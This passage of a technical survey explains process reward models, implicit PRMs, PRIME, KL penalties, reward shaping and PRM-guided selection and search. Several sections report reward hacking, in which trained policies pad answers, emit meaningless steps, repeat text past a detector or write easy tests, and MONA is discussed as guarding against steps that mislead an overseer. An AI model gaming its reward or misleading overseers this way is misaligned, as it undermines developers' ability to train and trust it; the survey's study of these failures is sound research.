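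Yuan and colleagues treat the optimism as a strength. They prove that the partial sum lies between the average score of the continuations and the highest one, approaching the average as β grows and the highest as β shrinks. The average corresponds to Math-Shepherd's soft label and the highest score to its hard label. They argue that a number in between could be more accurate because hard labels are too high and soft labels too low on difficult problems. But a soft label is too low only if it is used to predict how a stronger policy than the one that generated the rollouts would do. A number between two estimates is also not necessarily more accurate than either, and 0.97 is nearly the maximum.

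The formula also limits how high σ of the full score can be for a typical right answer. At the prompt the partial sum is zero, so exp(r_θ/β) must average 1 over the reference policy's answers. If that policy solves a problem half the time, the scores of its right answers cannot average more than β log 2, which is 0.035 at β = 0.05, and σ(0.035) is only 0.51. The network can still separate right answers from wrong ones, because the scores of wrong answers have no lower limit. But it cannot give a typical right answer a high probability of being right, as an outcome reward model with a head can.

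### Which step gets the credit?

The loss constrains only the total for each training answer. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* argues that this leaves the credit for individual steps "weakly identified". If solution C has a total of −2, the loss would be the same whether the network put all of it on the false last line or on the valid first line.

This is compatible with the formula, even though the formula derives every partial sum from the scores of finished answers. The formula averages over all the continuations the reference policy could write, but training data rarely contain more than one continuation of a long prefix. The network's scores for continuations missing from the data can vary freely, and the partial sums vary with them.

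One of Yuan and colleagues' results suggests that the scores can be useful even when they are not sensible forecasts. Dropping the reference model and scoring steps by the trained model's probabilities alone did not reduce accuracy in best-of-N selection. This is mathematically equivalent to using a reference model that picks every token at random, so the partial sum becomes a soft value for random continuations, which is not a useful quantity to predict. The selection results must therefore have a simpler explanation, perhaps that a competent model assigns higher probability to sound steps.

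### Selecting answers and finding errors

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs from Llama 3.1 8B on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. The models then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems by three different generators. The DPO version averaged 50.4% accuracy and the cross-entropy version 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training as the cross-entropy version. The choice of loss mattered, since a version trained with KTO, another preference loss, averaged only 45.7%, about the same as the 45.8% from the starting model's own probabilities without any reward training.

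Implicit PRMs did much worse at locating errors when Zhang and colleagues ran them on ProcessBench. Two 7-billion-parameter models, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, had average F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on PRM800K's human step labels. On GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, false alarms explain much of the gap. The EurusPRM models found 46.9% and 51.2% of the errors, close to the PRM800K model's 53.1%, but they accepted only 42.0% and 44.0% of the error-free solutions, compared with its 95.3%. A valid step often changes the chance of success very little, so its ideal implicit score is close to zero, and a small error in the network can push the score below the threshold for a good step.

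*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (presented in 2026) tested a remedy on four base models. Its prefix-value model still uses the log ratio, but divides the partial sum by the number of tokens and is trained at every token to predict the final outcome from this average. The loss is essentially the per-token loss of an outcome reward model, with the log ratio replacing the output head. The table compares the prefix-value model with the older implicit models, and its best-of-N figures are averages over two mathematics benchmarks.

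| Base model | Best-of-N: implicit PRM | Best-of-N: DPO | Best-of-N: prefix-value | ProcessBench: implicit PRM | ProcessBench: DPO | ProcessBench: prefix-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

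On three of the four base models, the methods nearly tie at selection but differ clearly at finding errors. We would expect this if the older losses constrain a solution's total score but only loosely constrain the scores of individual steps. Unfamiliar formatting may also have contributed, since the training solutions had tagged sections and those in ProcessBench do not. On two of the base models, the team also varied how much each token counted in the prefix-value loss. Weighting late tokens more heavily improved selection, while weighting early tokens more heavily improved error-finding.

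The remedy does not fully match training to use, because the loss trains the score of a whole prefix while the ProcessBench test uses the log ratio of a single step. The paper found that the single-step ratio worked better for all the implicit models. The best result, 45.6, is close to the 44.9 of Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter model. That model has an ordinary head, was trained on outcome labels, and gets its step scores by comparing its outputs at successive steps. Both results are well below 56.5. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on outcome labels limits error-finding more than the choice between a head and a log ratio does.

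### PRIME: updating the step scores during training

The ease of collecting these labels matters most in reinforcement learning, where a step scorer has to be updated as the policy changes. PRIME, the method introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), uses the labels to update the scorer during training. The policy and the implicit PRM start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, and a third copy stays frozen as the reference. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks them. PRIME discards prompts that are too easy or too hard. The implicit PRM then gives every token a reward and is trained on the checked outcomes. The policy's update combines the token rewards with the results of the program's check.

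Without discounting, the token rewards from any point to the end add up to the answer's full implicit score minus the sum of the rewards before that point. Before PRIME applies its own baseline, this partial sum therefore plays the same role as a critic's value at λ = 1. In PRIME's experiments, however, implicit PRMs worked better as sources of reward than as value models.

After 240 updates, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME had improved from 28.8% to 41.0% on average across seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, while one trained on the program's verdicts alone had improved from 28.8% to 36.9%. PRIME also reached the same training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples. Keeping the implicit PRM up to date was essential. Starting it as a copy of the policy worked better than starting with a PRM already trained on extra rollouts.

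PRIME's advantage was much smaller in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, which compared it with GRPO trained only on outcomes. PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on the two Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on the two Llama models. GRPO with the prefix-value model's step scores beat PRIME on all four, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The paper proposes a competing method, but its results give reason to doubt that PRIME's original gain carries over to other models.

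A log ratio does have one practical advantage over a head that outputs a single number. A language model computes probabilities for every possible next token in one pass, so it gives an implicit score for each. The same paper used these scores to update the policy on likely tokens that it had not sampled, which typically added 0.1 to 1.4 points to the policy's average.

PRIME requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead trains on pairs of attempts at the same task and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. Its loss compares the summed step scores of the two attempts, so it also doesn't determine how each sum is divided among the steps.

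### One network as reward, value and policy

In principle, one language model can serve as a reward model, a value function and a policy. Once the reference policy and β are fixed, the model's probabilities define a reward for every answer and a soft value for every prefix, and the model is already the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. Training it further on its own implicit reward, with the same reference and β, would therefore not improve it, so PRIME needs a policy separate from the model that supplies the reward.

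The combined network loses the value of the prompt because DPO cancels the constant β log Z(x), which is exactly the prompt's soft value. Since every partial sum starts from zero, the network does not show whether a problem is easy or nearly impossible, whereas a critic does. The values at later prefixes are also forecasts for the reference policy, not for the trained policy that the same network represents.

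A network trained as an implicit PRM can be a poor policy. The Llama model that Yuan and colleagues started from solved 45.2% of MATH-500 problems. After this training, it solved 25.8% with DPO and 28.6% with cross-entropy. Only the KTO version, which was the weakest at selection, improved, to 46.6%. If a network's implicit rewards always ranked right answers above wrong ones, sampling from it would give more right answers than sampling from the reference policy. The declines suggest that the DPO and cross-entropy networks give high rewards to wrong answers that the reference policy rarely writes and that training therefore seldom corrected.

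## How each score enters reinforcement learning

Rewards and values enter a reinforcement learning update at different points. Besta and colleagues divide a round of training into generation, assessment and training. The standard PPO set-up uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, the critic and a reference policy, which is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. One round runs in this order:

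1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A frozen reward model or a program scores each finished answer.
3. The frozen reference policy computes how probable it finds the same text, and the training code subtracts a penalty for any difference.
4. The critic predicts a value at every token, and generalised advantage estimation turns the rewards and values into advantages.
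5. The policy's parameters change so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely.
6. The critic's parameters change so that its predictions move towards the returns that followed.

Training updates only the policy and the critic. Generating answers takes most of the time, because the policy produces tokens one at a time, while a reward model can score a finished answer in a single pass.

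PPO can make several updates from one batch. At each update, it divides a token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Manning's overview of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, this limit often has no effect when developers make only one update per batch.

### The KL penalty

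The penalty in the third step is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] for an answer y to a prompt x. Averaged over the policy's answers, it equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies.

The retrained example policy opens like solution A with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4, and like B or C with probability 0.1 each instead of 0.3. The log ratio is log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 for answers that open like A and log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for the others. At β = 0.1, solution A's reward falls from 1 to 0.93 and solution B's rises to 1.11. The KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.33. Retraining raises the success rate from 0.65 to 0.75, so it changes the penalised objective by 0.10 − 0.33β, which is an improvement only if β is below about 0.30.

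*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the usual reason for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy from drifting towards text that scores highly but is poor or meaningless.

Developers can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the loss as a separate term. In the first case, the critic has to predict the penalty as well as the score. Manning notes that developers sometimes reduce or drop the penalty when training with verifiable rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that have left it out. Reducing or dropping the penalty is less risky when a program compares answers with a key, because the comparison depends less on whether the text is familiar.

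### Why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged

Let b(s) be any number computed from the prefix s alone. Subtracting it from the weight Ψ in the policy gradient removes the term b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) from the update. The average of this term over the steps a that the policy might take is

E[b(s) ∇ log π(a|s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible steps always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The result holds at every prefix and therefore for the whole update. It fails if b depends on the step taken, because b then can't be factored out of the sum.

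The first step of the running example confirms it. Let θ be the log-odds that the policy opens like solution A. The derivative of log π with respect to θ is 0.6 when the policy opens like A and −0.4 when it doesn't. With the action values as weights, the expected update is

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.192 − 0.132 = 0.060

With the advantages +0.15, −0.15 and −0.05 as weights, the average is 0.036 + 0.018 + 0.006, which is also 0.060. A baseline of 100 would give the same average, but a single sample would then move θ by roughly −60 or +40 times the learning rate, so estimating the average accurately would take a very large number of samples.

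The group mean in GRPO breaks the condition slightly, because it includes the answer's own reward. With K answers, the reward minus the group mean equals (1 − 1/K) times the difference between the reward and the other answers' mean reward. The policy samples the other answers independently, so their mean reward is a valid baseline, and including the answer's own reward only makes the update smaller. RLOO, a related method, uses the other answers' mean reward directly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the proof doesn't cover.

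The critic makes its predictions before it trains on the batch. If it trained first, its value for a prefix would partly reflect the answer the policy had just written, so the baseline would no longer depend on the prefix alone.

### Wrong rewards and wrong critics

At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but don't change the expected update. When λ is below 1, errors in its values for later prefixes also bias the update. The critic in the earlier example gives the prefix ending in 500 − 40 a value of 0.55 instead of 0.10 and is otherwise exact. If each line, rather than each token, counts as a step, this error makes the false step's average advantage too high by 0.45 at λ = 0 but by only 0.02 at λ = 0.95.

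An error in the reward changes what the policy learns, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the scorer wrongly accepts 440 as correct, and every failed solution that begins with solution C's opening ends in 440. The expected return after that opening rises from 0.60 to 1.00, and the value of the prompt becomes 0.77. The advantages of the three openings become +0.03, −0.27 and +0.23, so training favours C's opening over A's. More samples or a better critic would make this preference more certain, because both give more accurate estimates of the faulty reward.

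### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, carried out the classic study of how a wrong reward affects a policy. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled the training pairs for smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies on the proxies and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

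R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Proxies with more parameters or more training pairs allowed higher gold scores.

In those experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early. This result may be sensitive to the training settings, according to the paper. The result is consistent with the penalty's formula, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model's score.

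*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the same divergence with a process reward model. They multiplied the step scores from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and used the product as the only reward. On a set of hard problems, the PRM's score rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. They then scored the answers with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which they had not used in training. The average score was 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the PRM used in training. A policy trained with their own method, described below, averaged 0.14 and 0.20 on the two PRMs.

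The low score from the second PRM is good evidence that the first policy had learned the quirks of the first PRM. It is weaker evidence for Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that the second policy reasoned better, because both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right and the second PRM can also be wrong.

### What happens when step scores become rewards

A PRM can supply a reward after every step, and the return is the sum of these rewards. Three steps that each score 0.95 give a return of 2.85. If the policy adds seven steps that restate the problem, and each also scores 0.95, the return rises to 9.5, although the answer is no better.

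Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that policies learn to do this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO, adding a PRM's step scores to the reward for a right answer. They built the PRM with the Math-Shepherd procedure, using hard labels from eight completions per step. The policy's answers grew longer and its steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One such answer scored 146.42. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after the first pass through the data. A policy trained only on whether its answers were right scored 30.58%.

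This can happen even if the PRM's scores are accurate. A PRM trained on rollouts predicts the chance of reaching the right answer, and a restatement doesn't lower that chance, so it can accurately receive a high score. The PRM gave many of the meaningless steps low scores, between 0.1 and 0.2, but these still increased the sum because they were positive.

Adding an outcome reward model's score for the finished answer had no such effect, but it had no benefit either, and accuracy was 30.57%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the score added no useful information because a program was already checking the answers.

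Two common remedies failed when the team tested them on solutions with repeated lines. A fixed penalty for each step and dividing the rewards by the number of steps could both leave a padded solution with a higher return than the original. The team therefore proposed two other corrections. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so that good steps earn nothing and bad ones lose reward. *Delta* pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The later terms cancel in pairs:

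(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁

In this scheme, the last step of the answer gets no PRM reward, only the reward for a right answer. Gao and colleagues prove that the return from any earlier step then equals that step's own score plus the final reward, however many steps follow.

With both corrections, accuracy was 31.44%, slightly above the 30.58% with the outcome reward alone. The corrections removed the damage from the step scores, but the scores then had little effect on accuracy when the policy always chose its most probable token, with differences of −0.4 to +0.9 points across six models. When the policy sampled its tokens, the gains for the same six models were somewhat larger, at 0.4 to 1.8 points.

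### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add step rewards without changing which policies are best. Let Φ be a potential, meaning any function that gives a number to every prefix. When a step leads from prefix s to prefix s′, add to its reward

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(With a discount factor γ, the first term is γΦ(s′), but here γ is 1.) The condition is that Φ is zero at the end of every answer, including answers that the length limit cuts off.

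The proof takes one line. Over an answer that starts at the prompt s₀ and ends at s_T, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total reward becomes

R + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = R − Φ(s₀)

Every answer to a prompt loses the same amount, so shaping doesn't affect which answer or policy earns more. Starting from a later prefix s, the same cancellation leaves the original return minus Φ(s). With λ = 1, shaping is therefore identical to subtracting Φ(s) as a baseline, and by the earlier proof it leaves the expected update unchanged.

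The table uses the original policy's value as the potential and sets it to zero at the end. It also shows the total if an ideal judgement-trained PRM added 1 to the outcome reward for each correct step.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward for each step | +0.15, +0.15, +0.05 | −0.15, −0.40, +0.90 | −0.05, +0.30, −0.90 |
| Shaped total | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
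| Outcome plus sum of correctness scores | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The shaped totals are the outcome rewards minus the prompt's value of 0.65. The shaped rewards for single steps equal the advantages at λ = 0, because both measure the change in value. A restatement that leaves the value unchanged gets zero reward, so padding a solution with such restatements doesn't raise its total. If correctness scores are summed instead, the wrong solution C ties with solution B, and adding one restatement to C would give C the higher total.

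### Does the theorem vindicate process rewards?

The theorem covers only rewards that are differences in a potential that ends at zero, so it doesn't establish that rewarding steps is safe in general. If the training code simply adds up a PRM's scores, the theorem doesn't apply, as the totals of 2.85 and 9.5 show.

Even where the theorem applies, it isn't evidence that a particular PRM's scores are accurate, because it holds for every potential, including one made of random numbers. Learning can be faster with a good potential, which credits useful steps sooner, and slower with a bad one.

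The theorem also means that shaping can't achieve one of the main aims of using a judgement-trained PRM, which is to favour sound working. Solutions A and B both total 0.35, so shaping gives the policy no extra reason to prefer A. A developer who wants to discourage solution B has to change the objective. One way is to break the theorem's condition at the end of the answer by setting the potential of a finished solution to 1 if its working is sound and 0 otherwise. A's total then exceeds B's by 1. But the policy now has an incentive to exploit errors in that final score, and the theorem no longer protects against this.

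### Why prover advantages do not cancel

Setlur and colleagues use advantages as step rewards. These look like a case of shaping, since each is the change in a separate prover's chance of success, and the paper refers to potential functions when it introduces them. If the return added these advantages up, they would have no effect on what the policy learns, because their sum from a prefix s to the end of an answer is R − V_μ(s), where V_μ is the prover's value. R is a second copy of the outcome reward, and V_μ(s) is a baseline.

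The effect survives because the training objective applies each advantage only to its own step. The objective keeps the distribution of prefixes fixed at the previous policy's, so the update does not account for how a step changes the advantages available later. The weight on a step is therefore Q_π(s, a) + αA_μ(s, a), which includes none of the prover's later advantages.

In Solution B, with best-of-4 as the prover, the step 500 − 40 has an advantage of −0.59 and the lucky last line has one of +0.66. Summing them would give the false step +0.06 in this sample (summed before rounding), whereas crediting each advantage only to its own step leaves the false step with −0.59. The *Delta* correction of Gao and colleagues achieves a similar result in a different way, since each step's return contains its own PRM score but no later ones.

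The shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply when prover advantages are used to assign credit. The policy no longer follows the gradient of the outcome reward alone, and a prover that ranks steps badly can make the policy less likely to reach correct answers. The justification for prover advantages therefore has to come from the choice of prover and from the experiments.

### Why DeepSeek left process reward models out

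DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well without doing the task, and retraining the PRM takes resources and complicates training. The report says PRMs can help to rank answers or guide a search, but concludes that the benefit is too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning.

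These conclusions come from a developer's experience, not a published comparison. Other evidence from the time was also discouraging. Setlur and colleagues reported that using earlier automatically labelled PRMs as rewards gave a gain of only 1% to 2% over outcome reward models. However, the third reason depends partly on how the training code combines the scores.

### Paying the minimum instead of the sum

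Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores causes much of the reward hacking. Their method, PURE, sets each step's return to the lowest score among the remaining steps, or to zero if the step comes after the worst one. A solution with ten steps scored 0.95 therefore gets a return of 0.95, the same as a solution with three such steps.

In practice the method reweights the scores so that the lowest dominates, and the rest of the training code stays the same. If the scores are r₁ to rₙ, the reward for step i becomes

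rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With a temperature T close to zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. The team used T = 0.1.

The team trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When the PRM's scores were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. One cause was that the PRM scored lines that planned a solution higher than lines that attempted it, so the policy learned to write plans without ever solving the problem.

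With the minimum, the same model averaged 49.3 without an answer key, close to the 48.3 averaged by a policy rewarded only for right answers. It matched that policy's accuracy on MATH-500 with about 30% as many updates. When the team supplied answer keys for a tenth of the problems and combined both kinds of reward, the average rose to 53.3.

Most of that last gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5 and each of the other methods scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged 46.0, compared with 45.3 for outcome rewards. The evidence is stronger for the other two models, where the combined method led outcome rewards by 3.8 and 2.7 points and no single benchmark accounted for the lead. All the results are for the best checkpoint saved during each run, so they don't show how the models would score at the end of training.

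A policy can also exploit the minimum step score by writing less, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. At update 270, the policy trained on the PRM alone began answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows, and it gave these answers high scores. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run without answer keys. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports that in other studies, some policies added needless steps and others wrote hardly any.

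Training can fail even when a program checks answers against a key. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the program still marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to answers flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy produced other kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

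### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

VeriGate, a method by Agrawal and colleagues, uses the PRM only on prompts where the answer key gives no guidance. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. For example, a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts in a group. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the study, 45.6% of the problems in MATH gave no reward before training, and 39.9% still gave none after one pass with GRPO. The KL penalty still applies to these prompts, so the update may pull the policy back towards its starting point.

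If some answers in a group are right and others wrong, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. If all are wrong, then for each step it adds up the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the answer, subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in the step.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same number to all the sums for a prompt, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. This protects against a policy that raises every score equally, but not against one that pads an answer with extra steps. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, one with three steps and one with ten, and every step scores 0.95. The sums for the first steps are 2.85 and 9.5, and the average over all 13 steps is 4.46. Every step of the short answer gets a negative advantage,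 while the first six steps of the long one get positive advantages. The main protection is that the PRM has no influence if any answer in the group is right.

The experiments support this reading. The table gives unweighted averages over the study's six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 24.8 |
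| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version without a PRM | 26.6 |
| Product of PRM scores as the only reward | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every prompt | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups improved both ways of using its scores, by 16.7 and 6.1 points. With that restriction, assigning credit to single steps, as VeriGate does, added only 1.1 points over using one score for the whole answer. VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, was also small. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6 and GRPO 42.0.

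The abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models. These are averages of relative gains, and a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME inflates them because it counts as a 50% gain. The average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

### Rewarding a forecast but not its outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which deliberately limits credit to single steps. An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be, and that forecast is part of the step's reward. As in Uesato and colleagues' treatment of each step as a separate episode, the update credits the step with only its own reward, whether the plan later succeeds or fails.

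MONA is meant to prevent multi-step strategies that the overseer wouldn't approve. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded if the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that reward also reinforces the choice of tests, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of them, and an overseer who wants thorough tests has no reason to approve trivial ones.

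The overseer's forecast differs from a judgement of correctness because an overseer can prefer one valid opening to another, for example because it leaves easier arithmetic. The forecast also differs from a value because it doesn't estimate what the current policy will achieve, and training doesn't correct it when the policy does better or worse. If developers fitted the forecast to rollouts from the policy, a successful exploit would raise the label of the step that set it up, and training would again reward the policy for such steps.

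With MONA, the policy can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't recognize that the plan is good. MONA also doesn't prevent the policy from learning a step that directly misleads the overseer, because the reward for that step arrives immediately.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that automated graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A PRM that scores the chain of thought would conflict with this practice, but a PRM could still score steps in the answer itself.

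## How each score guides selection and search

Developers can use a score in two ways without training the policy. They can choose which of several finished answers to return, or choose which unfinished answers to extend while the policy is still writing. The first use only requires a score that is accurate for finished answers, but the second requires a useful score for every prefix. Mistakes also do more harm in the second use, because most searches can't return to a prefix they have dropped.

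### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores scores and returns the most common final answer. Score-weighted voting combines the two. It adds up the scores of all the samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ wᵢ over all samples i that end in a

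Here wᵢ is the score of sample i. If every wᵢ is 1, this is majority voting.

Suppose the policy writes five solutions to 18 × 25. Three give 450, with outcome reward model (ORM) scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. One gives 440 and scores 0.2, and one gives 460 and wrongly scores 0.9. Best-of-N returns 460 because that solution has the highest score, while weighted voting returns 450, whose scores total 1.8.

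Best-of-N depends on a single score, so drawing more samples also raises the risk of picking a wrong answer that the scoring model overrates, as Cobbe and colleagues noted. Plain voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. If a policy reaches the wrong answer, 440, half the time and the correct answer, 450, a fifth of the time, drawing more samples makes plain voting more likely to return 440. With enough samples, weighted voting returns 450 if solutions ending in 450 score, on average, more than 2.5 times as high as those ending in 440.

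Weighted voting needs scores with a fixed zero, such as an ORM's probabilities, and Bradley-Terry preference scores don't have one. Suppose two solutions with the answer 450 score 0.5 and 0.4, and one with the answer 440 scores 1.0. Then 440 wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Adding 1 to every score leaves the model's predicted preferences unchanged, but 450 now wins by 2.9 to 2.0. Using the exponentials of the scores as weights fixes this, because adding a constant to the scores then multiplies every total by the same factor. Best-of-N works with either kind of score.

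Voting also requires answers that a program can match. In *KARL*, an agent answered search questions with short factual strings, so voting was possible. Weighted voting did better than plain voting, and best-of-N did worse than both. Essays rarely match each other, so developers have to use best-of-N to choose among them.

Even a weak scorer can help when there are few samples. With two answers per problem, a score can break the tie when the answers disagree. On MATH-500, *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* reports 72.7% for weighted voting with two answers, compared with 70.0% for plain voting and 71.0% for a single answer generated by choosing the policy's most probable token at each step.

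Having a policy select the best of its own answers is a poor substitute for using a trained score. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) had small language models generate eight answers and then select the best. In six comparisons, this method was 2.4 to 14.1 percentage points less accurate than majority voting with the same number of generated tokens. The paper reports that the gap shrinks as models grow from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

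### Combining step scores

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, but selecting among solutions requires a single score for each solution. The right way to combine the step scores depends on what they estimate.

If a PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct given that all earlier steps are, then by the chain rule the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99 give a product of 0.29. Using only the last score, 0.99, would ignore the doubtful middle step. The minimum, 0.30, is close to the product here because only one score is low, but in a solution with forty steps that each score 0.99, the minimum is 0.99 and the product is 0.67. If the scores are accurate, the product is the right estimate, because a long solution has more places to go wrong. If the PRM scores every step slightly too low, the product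 unfairly penalises long solutions and the minimum is safer.

When scores are forecasts of success, answers should be ranked by their last score, not by the product of their scores, because each forecast replaces the ones before it. Suppose a right answer has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and a wrong one has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The last score ranks the right answer higher, 1.0 to 0.1. The product ranks the wrong answer higher, 0.081 to 0.02, and the minimum is 0.1 for both.

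| What each step score estimates | How to combine the scores |
|---|---|
| Whether this step is correct, given correct earlier steps | Product, or minimum |
| Whether the whole solution so far is correct | Last score |
| Chance of success after this step | Last score |
| Change in the chance of success | Sum |

The second row covers PRMs trained under Uesato and colleagues' rule, which labels every step after a major mistake as incorrect. In the fourth row, the sum is the final chance of success minus the prompt's value. The prompt's value is the same for every answer to a problem, so subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking.

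These rules assume exact scores, and experiments support them only in part. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on rollouts and found that the last score worked better than the product or minimum. Zhang and colleagues' results for rollout-trained PRMs were mixed, as the section on those models describes.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested six rules for turning step scores into a solution score. On 23 mathematics benchmarks, each rule was used to choose among eight solutions scored by the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues' team. The last score gave 72.7% accuracy, the minimum 72.2%, the average 72.1% and the product 72.0%. Cinquin and colleagues present this as a challenge to the earlier finding that the product was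 better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The PRM learned from rollout labels that a judge had filtered, so its scores fall somewhere between correctness and success, which gives no clear reason to prefer either the product or the last score. The sum (67.6%) and the maximum (68.8%) were significantly worse. A sum of positive scores favours solutions with more steps, and a maximum ignores every error if one step scores highly.

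### Beam search

Snell and colleagues' version of beam search has a budget of N prefixes and a branching number M:

1. The policy samples N possible first steps.
2. The PRM scores each resulting prefix.
3. The search keeps the N/M prefixes with the highest scores.
4. The policy samples M next steps from each of them, which brings the number of prefixes back to N.
5. The search repeats from the second stage until the solutions are finished or it has run for 40 rounds.
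6. Weighted voting chooses among the N finished answers.

The policy only proposes steps. In the second stage, the search uses a value to choose which partial answers to keep. In the last stage, it uses a terminal score, which rates a finished answer, to make the final selection. If M is 1, the search discards nothing and becomes ordinary sampling followed by selection.

In the running example, suppose the search can keep two of the three openings. The exact values of A's, B's and C's openings are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60, so it keeps A's and C's. Most of A's continuations will succeed, which helps the final vote.

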